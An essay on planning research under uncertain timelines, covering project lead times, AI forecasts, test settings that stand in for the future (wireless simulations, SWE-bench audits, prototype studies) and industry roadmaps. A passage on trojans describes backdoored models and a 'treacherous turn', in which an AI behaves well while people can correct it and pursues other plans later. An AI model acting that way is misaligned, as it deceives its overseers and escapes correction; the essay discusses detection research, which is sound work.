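
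### Lead times when the date is uncertain

Mosca's inequality uses a single number for z, whereas most people who plan research have only a rough idea of the date. Suppose a group wants to solve some problem before the need for a solution arises, and has two invented forecasts of when that will be:

| When the need arises | Later forecast | Earlier forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | 20% | 50% |
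| In 5 to 10 years | 30% | 30% |
| In 10 to 15 years | 15% | 10% |
| After 15 years | 35% | 10% |

A ten-year project started now is ready in time if the need arises after year 10. Under the later forecast, the chance of this is 15% + 35% = 50%, while a five-year project has an 80% chance of being ready in time. Under the earlier forecast, the chances fall to 20% for the ten-year project and 50% for the five-year one. The five-year project is therefore 1.6 times as likely as the ten-year project to be ready in time under the later forecast, and 2.5 times as likely under the earlier one.

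These ratios show how much better the long project has to be. Suppose its result is worth 200 units, twice the short project's 100, and a late result is worth nothing. Under the later forecast, the long project has an expected value of 100 units and the short one 80, so the group should choose the long project. Under the earlier forecast, the values are 40 and 50, so it should choose the short one, even though the problem and the quality of the solutions are the same.

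An earlier expected date can make a project less urgent. If the group waits five years to start the five-year project, its chance of finishing in time falls by 30 percentage points under either forecast. The same delay to the ten-year project lowers that chance by 15 points under the later forecast but only 10 under the earlier one, because under the earlier forecast the project would probably have been late even without the delay.

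A late solution often has some value. New signatures installed two years after a code-breaking machine arrives would still prevent forgeries from then on. A ten-year project may also produce something useful in its fourth year, and that part has a lead time of only four years. For both reasons, the simple calculation can undervalue long projects. But researchers may leave out the time other people need to adopt their results, which is eight years in the hospital example.

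### Ord's argument about when to work

In AI safety, the expected date affects what kind of work to do as well as which project to choose. The philosopher Toby Ord's 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* discusses this for existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future).

Ord argued that people see the future less clearly the further away it is. Somebody who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may learn afterward that another risk was more important, that policy would have been a better approach, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Later researchers will know more about the threat and may have better tools. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

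Some work loses value if people put it off. A field heading in the wrong direction should correct its course early, and training is worth more to somebody who will use it for longer. Recruitment can also grow exponentially for a while, so Ord suggested that one early hour of it might produce a hundred hours of later work. Some research also has many stages that must be done in order, like the floors of a skyscraper. Ord was least sure how much this mattered, since the business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most.

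He concluded that people should spend the next decade mainly on choosing a direction, building skills and recruiting, and leave most of the specific research for later decades. He allowed for early research that would show whether a risk was credible or make the subject respectable enough to attract academics.

This advice depends on when human-level AI is expected. Ord relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among a subgroup of leading researchers, which gave him 25 to 35 years. A research community that grows by 10% a year is about 17 times as large after 30 years but only 1.8 times as large after six, so recruitment has much less time to produce results if the research is needed soon. Nearsightedness also matters less over a shorter period, because AI systems six years from now are more likely to resemble today's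 than those 30 years from now are. Even if the survey's dates were still right, Ord's decade of preparation ended in 2024, and by his own schedule the balance should now be shifting toward specific research.

### Which research each AI forecast favours

Many forecasts of advanced AI have moved earlier. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) reported that Metaculus, a forecasting website, gave a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can do, by 2041. The researcher Ajeya Cotra had recently moved her median date for transformative AI, a related idea, from 2050 to 2040. By July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed October 2032 for the first general AI system and August 2028 for a weaker version.

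*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey of experts and people with strong forecasting records, reports much later dates. The median year for AGI was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the forecasters, assuming it arrives before 2100. The AI Futures Project, another forecasting group, tracks the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) estimates that this length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate it grows 32-fold in less than two years, so people who expect the trend to continue tend to expect early dates.

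Part of the gap between 2032 and 2050 comes from different definitions. The institute's respondents had to imagine AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Safety researchers may need their results well before that, for instance when companies start letting AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction) do work in which mistakes have serious consequences. Researchers should therefore ask when their results will be needed, which may not be when AGI arrives.

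With that qualification, lead times and Ord's argument suggest roughly the following for work started in late 2026:

| If the need arises around | Work that could be ready | Work that could be wasted |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Testing current models, monitoring AI agents, emergency procedures | New theory, training new researchers |
| 2032 | New methods for systems like today's, a first group of new doctoral graduates | Theory that needs a decade or more |
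| 2050 | Basic theory, new research institutions, large-scale recruitment | Detailed work on current designs that later systems replace |

The main danger in research is finishing too late if the results are needed soon, and solving the wrong problem if they are needed much later. Some work avoids both dangers. For example, a good method for checking whether an AI system is hiding its intentions would be useful in 2028, and might still be useful in 2050 if it did not depend on the details of one system's design.

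### If AI systems will do much of the research

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI set a target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A safety researcher who thinks this target is plausible has a new reason to put off work that AI may soon do much faster.

A hypothetical example shows how strong the reason to wait can be. Suppose a project would take people ten years, and automated researchers that work five times as fast will arrive in three years. If people start now, they complete three years' worth of work by then, and the automated researchers do the remaining seven years' worth in 1.4 years, so the project ends after 4.4 years. If everyone waits, the automated researchers do all the work in two years, and the project ends after five. Three years of human work bring the result forward by only about seven months.

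Now suppose the first four years of the project cannot go faster, perhaps because people have to watch how a system behaves in use or negotiate a common standard. If work starts now, that part is finished in year 4 and automated researchers complete the rest in 1.2 years, so the project ends after 5.2 years. If work starts in year 3, the project ends after 8.2 years, so here the three years of early work save three full years. People who expect automated researchers should therefore begin with whatever those researchers could not speed up.

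Another priority is work that people need before they can rely on automated researchers. A laboratory cannot safely hand the problem of making AI systems trustworthy to systems it has no reason to trust, so it first has to develop a way to check their results.

Quantum computing offers an early example of how much such checks help. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) describes using language models to search for better factoring circuits. The search brought the count below one billion Toffoli gates, compared with about 2.7 billion in the 2019 design. Researchers can verify such circuits, so they can let a language model try many ideas and keep only those that work. A claim that an AI system will behave well in untested situations is much harder to verify. Progress in circuits is therefore weak evidence that automation will help safety research as much,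 though it suggests that AI could shorten z for cryptographers.

Waiting also carries the risk that the expected date is wrong. If the automated researchers arrive in year 10 instead of year 3, a group that started immediately will have just finished, while one that waited will have no results for another two years. In the first version of the example, even the seven months could matter if the results were needed in year 4.5.

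### The case against planning on early dates

A group that wrongly plans on early dates may lose more than one that wrongly plans on late ones. In the earlier example, the long project was worth twice as much as the short one. If the group believes the earlier forecast but the later one is correct, it chooses the short project and gets 80 units instead of 100. If it makes the opposite mistake, it gets 40 instead of 50. It should therefore switch to the short project only if it thinks the earlier forecast is more than two-thirds likely to be correct. The threshold depends on the values, and would be lower if the long project were only slightly better. Still, thinking that early dates are somewhat more likely than not is not in itself a reason to abandon long projects.

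Forecasts can also change faster than research programmes can. The Metaculus figures for general AI moved by about nine years between 2022 and 2026, though the wording of the questions may account for some of that, and they could move back. A group that cancels a ten-year project because of a forecast cannot recover the lost years if the forecast later reverts. Prominent single figures can also mislead. The estimated requirement for breaking RSA-2048 was several times higher at measured error rates than the number usually quoted.

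People who favour early dates can reply that the late forecasts may be wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute itself says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. They can also argue that the earliest cases deserve extra weight because they leave less time to correct a mistake. This second argument works only if something useful can be done in that time. Under the earlier forecast, there is a 50% chance that the need arises within five years, before either project is ready. A group that takes such dates seriously needs projects that will be ready in a year or two, and gains little by shortening a ten-year plan to seven.

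A field can also support projects of several lengths at once. If nearly everyone moves to two-year projects, the best of those will soon have people working on them, and one more researcher may contribute more by working on a ten-year problem.

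## Test settings that stand in for the future

Researchers need to test their work before anyone can use it in the setting they have in mind, so they test it in a substitute, such as a simulation, a set of exercises for software, or a room with volunteers. Decisions about what goes into the substitute bring assumptions about the future into a field's everyday work.

An assumption fixes a condition of the test, which limits the results the test can produce. Researchers treat those results as evidence of what works and take many of their next problems from the failures, so they can miss problems that the test rules out. For example, if engineers test the control program for Jackson's lift on a rig with a new brake, the brake keeps their assumption about stopping distance true throughout the test, so nobody sees or studies the failures that a worn brake would cause.

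Results influence the choice of new problems especially strongly in machine learning, where researchers compete on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of scoring. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) advises safety researchers to choose problems that are important, neglected and tractable. It treats a problem as more likely to be tractable if it has a measurable benchmark and researchers are making progress on it. This is sensible advice for one person, but it means that building a benchmark makes a problem more attractive to work on. A problem that the benchmark leaves out may look intractable only because nobody has built a test for it.

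### Simulated radios and real ones

A mobile ad hoc network is a group of portable devices that relay messages for one another without fixed base stations. Each device follows a routing protocol, a set of rules for finding a path to the recipient. Experiments with dozens of moving devices are difficult, so in the early 2000s nearly all published research on these networks relied on simulation. Kotz, Newport and colleagues (2004), in *Experimental evaluation of wireless simulation assumptions*, listed six assumptions about radio that many of the simulations shared:

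- The ground is flat.
- Each radio covers a circular area.
- Every radio reaches equally far.
- Links are symmetric, so a device can reply to any device it hears.
- Reception is perfect within range and absent beyond it.
- A simple formula gives the signal strength at any distance.

Most published studies used simple radio models without checking how much their results depended on them. Kotz and colleagues sorted the simulation papers from two mobile networking conferences between 1995 and 2002 and found that, even in the best years, papers with simple or flat-ground models clearly outnumbered those with good ones. They admit the sorting took a fair amount of judgment.

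Kotz and colleagues compared the assumptions with measurements by sending people carrying 40 laptops onto an athletic field of about 225 by 365 metres. Everyone walked continuously, going straight to a random spot in another part of the field and then picking another. Every three seconds each laptop broadcast a short message, or beacon, giving its position, and the others logged what they received. Some laptops failed, leaving 53 minutes of usable data from 32 laptops. Most of the analysis used only the western half of the field, which was flat. This favoured the assumptions, since hills and buildings could not interfere.

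The assumptions still failed. Laptops received 44% of the beacons they could have received, and the chance of reception fell gradually with distance instead of dropping off at a maximum range. The chance of reception also depended on which way the two antennas pointed, partly because people's bodies blocked the signal. At a given distance, it differed by 10 to 15 percent between quarters of the same flat ground. When one laptop received a beacon from a second, the second received the first's next beacon only 76% of the time on average. Average signal strength did follow a simple curve, but individual signals varied too much to predict from distance alone.

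A false assumption may not matter if it leaves the conclusions unchanged. To find out, Kotz and colleagues ran the same routing software in a simulator, using the movements and traffic they had recorded on the field. Their best radio model included random variation in signal strength. It came fairly close to the share of data packets that reached their destination in the field:

| Routing protocol | Delivered on the field | Delivered in the best simulation |
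|---|---|---|
| AODV | 42.3% | 46.8% |
| APRL | 17.5% | 17.7% |
| ODMRP | 62.6% | 56.9% |

They then removed the random variation, so that every signal travelled the same distance. In this simpler simulation, AODV and APRL delivered far more packets than they had on the field, because links failed less often and routes lasted longer. The ranking changed too. With the best model, ODMRP beat AODV in light traffic, as it had on the field, and about equalled it in heavy traffic. Without the variation, AODV did at least as well as ODMRP at every traffic level. A team using the simpler model to decide which protocol to develop could have picked the wrong one.

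The simpler model also makes it easy for a device to tell which others are its neighbours, because reception is perfect up to a fixed distance. With real radios, two devices may connect, lose each other and reconnect during a short walk, so the protocol needs a way to decide when a link has really gone. Researchers who work only with the simpler model have little reason to study this problem.

The experiment took place on one field, and each protocol ran for about 15 minutes with one level of traffic, so the results for heavier traffic come from simulation alone. Kotz and colleagues also chose settings for their best model that matched the ranges they had observed, which makes its accuracy less impressive than that of a prediction made beforehand. They say they neither confirm nor refute any other published study.

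The field was itself a substitute for the places where people would use such networks. Kotz and colleagues chose a site away from the campus wireless network and set every card to the same fixed transmission speed, although most cards at the time adjusted their speed automatically. They suggested that a fixed speed might be another assumption and left its effects for later work.

### Software issues judged by automatic tests

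SWE-bench is a benchmark for AI systems that write software. Each problem consists of a program and a written report of something that needs fixing. The system changes the code, and automatic tests check whether the change works. OpenAI released a checked version called SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, it consists of 500 problems taken from issues in 12 open-source Python projects.

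These choices make sense for a benchmark, because public projects provide real problems and automatic tests are easy to run. They also imply a future in which AI programmers receive a written account of the fault, work on well-known Python projects and finish when the tests pass. A company that wants help with a large private program in another language needs performance under these conditions to carry over to its own. It may also need a system that asks questions when the request is unclear, which does not raise the score on a benchmark where nobody can answer.

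According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the benchmark soon became a standard measure in announcements of leading models, and OpenAI used such measurements in its framework for tracking dangerous capabilities. When the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months, OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark.

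OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team checked any faults they reported. They found that 59.4% of the problems had tests or descriptions with faults serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required specific implementation details and so rejected many working solutions.

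The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which OpenAI selected because a model often failed them. About 82 problems were faulty, or 16% of the full 500, but that is enough to make the top scores hard to interpret. A system that scores 80.9% fails about 95 problems. If no system could solve any of the 82 faulty ones, they would account for most of those failures, and the highest possible score would be about 84%. A developer who treated the failures as a list of skills to improve would then spend much of the effort on faults in the benchmark.

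OpenAI also found that the models' training data included some of the problems and solutions. When a test is too strict, a model that remembers the original fix can pass by reproducing the exact details it requires, while a model that works out a different solution fails. Beyond some point, higher scores may therefore reflect better memory instead of better programming.

Passing the tests is also different from satisfying a project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. They might accept a working change that fails an overly strict test, or refuse a passing change because it is hard to read, duplicates existing code or breaks something that no test covers. OpenAI's audit provides little evidence about how often maintainers would refuse passing changes, since it focused mainly on problems that a model had often failed. Researchers could measure this by showing maintainers passing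 changes by AI systems and by people, without revealing who wrote them. The human changes would provide a baseline, because maintainers reject many of those too.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-bench Verified and suggested SWE-bench Pro instead. It then audited SWE-bench Pro too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken, and warns that faulty evaluations can distort safety assessments and research priorities. The warning is somewhat more credible because OpenAI had promoted both benchmarks, but the company also sells coding models and has an interest in how people measure them.

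### Small problems or realistic ones

For future systems that do not exist yet, Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend studying what they call microcosms, simpler problems that researchers can work on today and that share many important features with a problem expected later. They argue against going too far in making a misleading test more realistic when the system does not exist yet.

They argue that nearly all progress in machine learning comes from concrete goals that researchers can measure. A problem that includes every expected feature of a future AI system may be too hard for any current method, and if every method scores zero, researchers cannot tell which is the most promising. On a smaller problem, researchers can try an idea, see it fail and move on quickly. Each result also helps them choose the next experiment, so information is most useful early in the work. Some of today's methods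 may also scale up well enough to become part of future systems.

Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of trojans, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in an AI model. A model with a trojan behaves normally until its input contains a secret trigger, such as a particular pattern in an image. They see this as a small-scale version of a "treacherous turn", in which an advanced AI system behaves well while people can still correct it and pursues other plans once they can't. They discuss a method that can detect trojans with high accuracy by searching for possible triggers. The triggers it finds don't look like the originals, but engineers can still use them to remove the behaviour.

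The wireless experiments are a useful test of this argument, though they come from another field. The simplest radio models had the practical advantages Hendrycks and Mazeika want, since they needed few resources, were easy to measure, and let researchers try many ideas. Yet they ranked AODV level with or above ODMRP when field results showed the reverse, and repeating the simulation would have made researchers more confident of the wrong ranking. Fast experiments on a small problem are useful only if the problem keeps whatever makes one method better than another, and those experiments may not reveal what that is.

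But the same experiments are also evidence against making test settings as realistic as possible. Kotz and colleagues' best model still used flat ground and symmetric links, and it came within about 10% of the measured delivery rates on that field. It differed from the model that reversed the ranking mainly in random variation in signal strength. A small problem can therefore work well if it keeps the right features, and one way to identify those features is to test it against something closer to real use. Kotz and colleagues recommended simple models for exploring a wide range of designs and more realistic ones for comparing or verifying protocols.

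A cheap simulation that is often wrong can still help a team choose which designs to test under realistic conditions. Suppose the team has 20 designs and can afford to test three. If it picks three at random, it has a 15% chance of including the best design. If the simulation places the best design in its top three 60% of the time, testing those three makes the team four times as likely to include it. But if the simulation gives higher scores to designs with a feature that does harm in real use, the best design may almost never reach the top three, and the team would do better to choose at random.

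Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledge the main weakness of research on trojans, which is that it could prove irrelevant if hidden behaviour in advanced AI is very different from today's trojans. They thought there was at least some chance that the research would carry over, partly because they expected deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks, to remain the dominant approach. Deep learning was still dominant in 2026.

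A planted behaviour may not resemble one that arises without anyone intending it. Researchers who plant a trojan know the trigger, so they can score a detection method exactly. Nobody would know the trigger for a treacherous turn, and the system might choose its moment using information the researchers had never considered. As a partial check, researchers could test methods developed on one kind of hidden behaviour on another kind that a different group had produced in a different way. If the best methods stayed the best, researchers would have more reason to expect them to transfer to unintended behaviour. If the ranking changed, they would know that their small problem had left out something important.

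### The present–future gap

Designers who test a new device with volunteers face the same difficulty, and people's habits also change. In the 2017 essay *Evaluation of Prototypes and the Problem of Possible Futures*, Salovaara, Oulasvirta and Jacucci call this problem the present–future gap. The prototype and its test exist now, but people will use the finished product in partly unknown circumstances. The essay argues that researchers in human–computer interaction took most of their evaluation methods from the behavioural and social sciences, which usually study the world as it is.

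Salovaara and colleagues divide the work into three stages. In *envisioning*, designers imagine a technology and the future in which people will use it. In *concretisation*, they recreate parts of that future in a test by choosing participants, tasks, equipment and a place. In *projection*, they interpret what happened in the test as evidence about the future they imagined. Projection differs from prediction, which estimates what will happen. A team can project from its test to a future in which every student has a tablet without claiming that this future is likely.

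Designers have many methods for envisioning, such as brainstorming and writing scenarios, but Salovaara and colleagues found little guidance on how to account for the future in concretisation, the stage at which an assumption becomes a test condition. A mistake at this stage will also affect the projection.

The main example is Classroom 2000, a 1990s project in early ubiquitous computing, the idea of building computers into everyday surroundings. University students did not yet use phones, tablets or laptops in lectures. The researchers gave them a tablet-like system for taking notes and studied how they used it. Later experience confirmed some of the benefits they found, including the system's usefulness to students who did not normally take notes.

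The Classroom 2000 researchers did not discover what became the main difficulty with computers in class. Students with a networked device can do something else during the lecture, and they may stop taking notes if the material is online. The prototypes did only one thing and offered little opportunity for distraction, so the researchers could measure whether the device helped students take notes, but not whether students would rather read messages from their friends.

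Salovaara and colleagues suggest that an early warning might have spared education some of these problems. This is speculation, made with the benefit of hindsight. It was not obvious in the 1990s that the same device would carry lecture notes, messages and games. But the researchers at the time could have tested for this without being confident it would happen, by putting a game and a messaging program on half the devices and comparing the two groups. A small difference would have reassured them somewhat, while a large one would have alerted them to a possible problem with attention years before most students owned such a device.

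The choice of what to measure can restrict a test as much as the equipment does. Lindley, Coulton and Sturdee observe in *Implications for Adoption* that studies of prototypes rarely consider in detail what it would mean for a technology to come into general use. Their example is the air-filled bicycle tyre. In the 1890s, some engineers saw it as a way to reduce vibration and others as a way to go faster, while sceptics thought it ugly and prone to deflation. Engineers who tested only vibration would have learned nothing about speed or punctures. People often use a technology for something other than its original purpose, so researchers who measure only the intended benefit may miss the reason people eventually adopt it.

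### Taking features out and putting them in

Researchers can bring a test closer to an imagined future through *control*, which removes or restricts present-day features they don't expect to last, and *staging*, which adds features that don't exist yet. A study of fully digital note-taking might use control to remove pens and paper from the room, and staging to fill the device with invented course material. The table below lists the techniques that Salovaara and colleagues describe and what each can distort.

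| Technique | Example | Possible distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowing (control) | Studying map navigation only when people need the map immediately | The results may not apply to leisurely exploration |
| Stabilising and removal (control) | Testing outdoor screens only in cloudy weather, or using a treadmill in place of a street | The setting may produce behaviour that would not occur outside it |
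| Inhibition (control) | Telling people not to use their usual messaging tools | People may behave less naturally |
| Gamification (mainly control) | Making a map study into a contest between teams | People may act differently when they are not competing |
| Propping (staging) | Having a hidden person play the part of unfinished software | The researchers may build the wrong future, and high costs may limit the number of participants |
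| Setting selection and feature promotion (staging) | Testing group messaging at a crowded sports event, where friends often get separated | The results may depend on the unusual setting |
| Repetition (staging) | Asking people to post messages again and again | The messages may not be ones that people would choose to send |
| Recruiting (staging) | Choosing skilled video game players to try a 3D map | The players may differ from future users in other ways |

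Whether a distortion matters depends on the question being studied. Messages that people write on demand are poor evidence of what they want to tell their friends, but they may work well for testing a new way of typing.

A comparison of flat and 3D maps on mobile phones shows how the techniques interact. Most people knew flat maps much better, so testing ordinary participants would have put the 3D map at a disadvantage. The researchers instead recruited competitive players of the shooting game *Counter-Strike*, whom they expected to navigate well in three dimensions. They also built a detailed model of a city centre, set the tasks in a fixed order, stopped participants from switching to other applications and kept them inside the modelled area. This made the comparison fairer. But Salovaara and colleagues point out that the players may have been unusually competitive, which could have affected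 the results, and that the study provided little evidence about people exploring a city at leisure.

A test with too little staging is too much like the present, but too much staging can be so expensive that only a few people take part. Without enough control, participants may fall back on present-day habits that don't fit the imagined future, but with too much they can't behave naturally. One technique can also create a need for another. For example, a convincing prototype may lead participants to expect functions it doesn't have, so researchers have to restrict what participants try to do.

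Salovaara and colleagues say that control is safest for features that will not exist in the future the researchers imagine, or that have no bearing on their question. The first condition offers limited reassurance, because the absence of those features is often the assumption in doubt. If researchers take away everyone's pens because they expect digital notes to replace paper, the study cannot show that people would go back to paper. Running some sessions with pens in the room would be safer. If people ignored them, the researchers would have better evidence for a future without paper.

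The essay applies best to devices that work on their own. A new way to pay in an online shop, for example, may need a full product catalogue and a delivery system before anyone can test it properly. Its designers may have to use today's versions of both, even though future versions might be different. The list of techniques is incomplete, and Salovaara and colleagues offer it mainly to help researchers think. They do not show that teams who use it reach more accurate conclusions.

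### Whether the conclusions will hold

Scientists have several names for the ways a study can be sound. Internal validity concerns whether the factor the researchers varied is linked to the change they observed. External validity concerns whether the result applies to other people, places and conditions. Salovaara and colleagues argue that only external validity extends to the future, and they propose a separate term for this part of it, *projective validity*. A study has high projective validity if its conclusions hold in the future contexts relevant to it.

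Nobody can measure projective validity when the study ends. It may become clear only years later, or never, if the imagined future does not arrive. For example, equipment for a particular kind of disaster may go indefinitely without being used in a real one.

Salovaara and colleagues suggest that researchers instead state a *margin of tolerance*, the range of futures in which they expect their conclusions to hold. They should say how far ahead they are looking, which features of the future they need to stage or control, the details of those features, and which present-day features they expect to stay the same. For a digital note-taking system, a team might look five years ahead and assume a tablet with a stylus, a screen of at least 150 dots per inch and software that recognises 97% of handwriting correctly. It might also assume that sharing notes will be easy and that portable devices will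 still have limited battery power.

If the handwriting software turns out to recognise only 80%, readers will know that the study's conclusions may not apply. Without a stated margin, researchers could more easily explain away awkward results or claim to have anticipated whatever happened. The team also has to give reasons for the margin, because stating a wide one does not make a study reliable. Salovaara and colleagues accept that the judgment is subjective.

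Researchers can test part of the margin by repeating the study under different conditions. They could run the note-taking study with 90% recognition, or with students who find sharing difficult, and see whether the main finding holds. Salovaara and colleagues recommend more replications of this kind, since researchers usually repeat a study only to become more confident in the original result. Kotz and colleagues similarly advised people who simulate networks to try a range of settings, because changing one setting can affect some protocols much more than others. This may take only extra computing time in a simulation, but a study with volunteers needs new participants for each condition, so researchers have to pick the few assumptions that seem most likely to change the result.

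The margin also depends on how much anyone can know about the future. For an update due next month, the margin may be a narrow range of numbers around conditions the designers already know. When a product is 20 years away, experts may not even agree on which futures are possible. Salovaara and colleagues say that a study can then show only that people would find the prototype useful in at least one possible future.

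Comparing old tests with what happened afterward would provide more direct evidence. Many companies already monitor how products perform after launch, but Salovaara and colleagues say they rarely use the results to improve how they evaluate the next prototype. The comparison is much easier if the original team wrote down its margin, because a later team can then check each assumption separately and see which failed assumptions changed the conclusions.

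## Shared scenarios, promises and roadmaps

Many of the teams whose wireless simulations Kotz and colleagues examined made the same assumptions about radio. An assumption can spread through a field because a promise attracts funding, an industry agrees on a timetable, or researchers want results they can compare with earlier ones. Once funders, suppliers and reviewers have planned around it, a researcher who doubts it finds it harder to work on alternatives.

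### From promise to requirement

The Dutch scholar Harro van Lente, one of the founders of the sociology of expectations, began asking in the early 1990s why engineers choose one direction of research over another. He first supposed that expectations filled gaps in what engineers knew. He later concluded that engineers and companies often start by imagining a world in which a technology already matters, and then decide what they should do about it.

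Van Lente's promise–requirement cycle describes how such an imagined world turns into a list of research problems:

1. Researchers or companies promise that a technology will do something valuable. The picture is still vague.
2. Other people take the promise seriously enough to put it on an agenda, such as a government programme or a company's research strategy.
3. They ask what the technology would have to do for the promise to come true. The answers become requirements.
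4. Funders pay for projects to meet the requirements. The money gives researchers a protected space, in which the technology does not yet have to compete with established products.
5. The results, even partial ones, support a new and usually more specific promise, and the cycle begins again.

Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, say that the gap between the promise and the actual work may shrink as the cycle repeats, but does not always.

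The assumption becomes harder to question as research builds on it. Anyone at a conference can dispute the claim that membranes could replace distillation. Two cycles later, a doctoral student may be trying to make a membrane that survives a certain temperature. The project is meant to test whether the membrane can meet that requirement, but not whether factories will want membranes.

Van Lente and Arie Rip studied membranes in *The Rise of Membrane Technology* (1998). Membranes are thin barriers that let some substances through and hold others back, and engineers use them to filter liquids and gases. At conferences and in interviews, van Lente kept hearing people ask about competitors, including what Shell was planning, what Japan's research programmes contained and how far the Californian companies had got. They talked about opportunities they could not miss. As more groups responded, "membrane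 technology" seemed more real as a field, and others felt more pressure to join. One interviewee took van Lente's research as further proof that membrane technology was important, because somebody at a university was writing its history.

Promises also support one another. Advocates of a new membrane material can appeal to the promise of membrane technology in general, and advocates of membrane technology can appeal to the widespread belief in technical progress. Van Lente found that decision makers in companies and government were often already convinced that some technology must be promising, so they only had to decide which one.

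Van Lente and Rip's study is good evidence of how people justified their choices, but it cannot establish how much membrane research there would have been without the talk of races and boats, because there is no similar field without such talk to compare it with. Watching competitors can also be sensible. If Shell tests a membrane and keeps investing, its rivals learn something about the membrane. But if Shell and its rivals are investing mainly because of each other, ten research programmes may rest on no more evidence than one.

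Expectations can also collapse. Borup and Konrad describe cycles of hype and disappointment in information technology and biotechnology, in which a shared expectation grows and then people suddenly stop coordinating around it. It may grow again later, sometimes with almost the same content. They also describe "nanotechnology" as an umbrella term that brought together existing work in materials physics, chemistry and biochemistry. Some scientists found the label limiting as well as useful. Borup and Konrad wrote their paper as background for a workshop and give no figures for how often any of this happens.

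### Moore's law as a timetable

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling about every year, and he expected this to continue for a decade. In 1975 he changed the period to two years, but the figure commonly repeated in the industry became 18 months. Mollick (2006) therefore treats Moore's law as a sequence of related laws, which the industry came to accept as fact because of foreign competition.

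Competition from Japan also led American chipmakers to set up SEMATECH, a joint research consortium. In *International Technology Roadmaps*, Spencer and Seidel (2004) describe how its planning workshops of 1987 and 1988 developed into a roadmap for the whole US industry. Both men worked at SEMATECH, and Seidel led one of the roadmap's working groups.

Chipmakers had a practical reason to plan together. They print circuits on silicon by lithography, which uses light, a patterned mask and a light-sensitive coating. Printing smaller features may require a new version of each, as well as better instruments to measure the result, and these often come from different companies. A company that develops a new coating four years before any machine can use it may never recover its costs, and a shared date reduces that risk.

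In November 1992 about 200 people from industry, universities and government met in Texas to draw up a 15-year roadmap. Moore himself chaired the workshop. Its targets included the following, where DRAM is the ordinary working memory of a computer:

| Target | 1992 | 1995 | 1998 | 2001 | 2004 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature size (micrometres) | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
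| DRAM bits per chip | 16 million | 64 million | 256 million | 1 billion | 4 billion | 16 billion |
| DRAM chip area (mm²) | 132 | 200 | 320 | 500 | 700 | 1,000 |

The memory on a chip quadruples every three years, which is Moore's law with a doubling time of 18 months. Eleven working groups started from such figures and worked out what each part of the manufacturing process would have to achieve. They also divided up the cost of processing a silicon wafer. Lithography, for example, could account for 35% of it.

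The central assumption of the industry's 1994 roadmap revision was that Moore's law would hold for another 15 years. Spencer and Seidel say that many experts challenged this because keeping up the pace would be so difficult. The committee kept the assumption because the participants could not agree on how progress would slow. The nearly 300 participants could also divide up the work much more easily for a definite trend than for a slowdown that nobody could date. The trade publication Semiconductor Digest later wrote that the roadmap was intended to serve as "an industry standard Moore's Law".

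The roadmap became international in the late 1990s. Later editions gave near-term targets year by year and used colours to show how close the industry was to meeting each one. Red meant that nobody knew a solution that factories could use. By about 2001, most of the red areas began within five years, which is a short time to get from research to a working factory. A red cell gave researchers a strong basis for a grant application, because it marked a dated requirement that the industry said it did not know how to meet.

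Planners used roadmaps to set research priorities. At one of the early SEMATECH workshops, planners realized that a chip with more than two layers of wiring would need very flat insulation between the layers. Spencer and Seidel say this led SEMATECH to concentrate on chemical-mechanical planarization, a way of polishing each layer flat. Participants in the 1992 workshop concluded that the industry was investing too little in design, testing and packaging compared with manufacturing, and SEMATECH's board ordered work on these areas to begin in 1993. In the foreword to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2003), the organizers hoped to encourage companies to share the cost of research more evenly. These examples do not show how much money moved to the red cells, or how much would have gone there anyway.

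The roadmap also affected which problems researchers left alone. In 1992 the planners considered only mainstream silicon technology, known as CMOS, so an engineer working on a device made from another material had no target in the roadmap to cite.

### How far the forecast fulfilled itself

Moore came to think that his law had gone from recording progress to causing it. Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* quotes him calling it "something that almost drove the semiconductor industry". The old roadmaps offer a rough way to check this, because the industry could miss their targets.

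The industry reduced feature size faster than planned. The 1992 targets were 0.12 micrometres in 2004 and 0.10 in 2007. The 2003 edition projected that chipmakers would introduce memory chips at 0.09 micrometres in 2004, more than three years ahead of the old schedule. The two roadmaps may not measure exactly the same dimension, but the lead is too large for that to matter much. Companies were probably early because each could see from the published targets what its rivals would have, and therefore what it needed to beat.

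The industry missed its target for memory per chip. Manufacturers started selling 16-billion-bit memory chips about a decade after the 2007 target. Smaller features alone could not have met it, because shrinking features from 0.5 to 0.10 micrometres fits only 25 times as much into the same area, and the target required 1,024 times as much memory. The planners expected much of the rest to come from making chips almost eight times larger. Large chips are expensive and more likely to contain a defect, and memory makers kept theirs small. The target that the industry met depended on suppliers working to a common schedule, whereas the memory target also required customers to pay for much larger chips.

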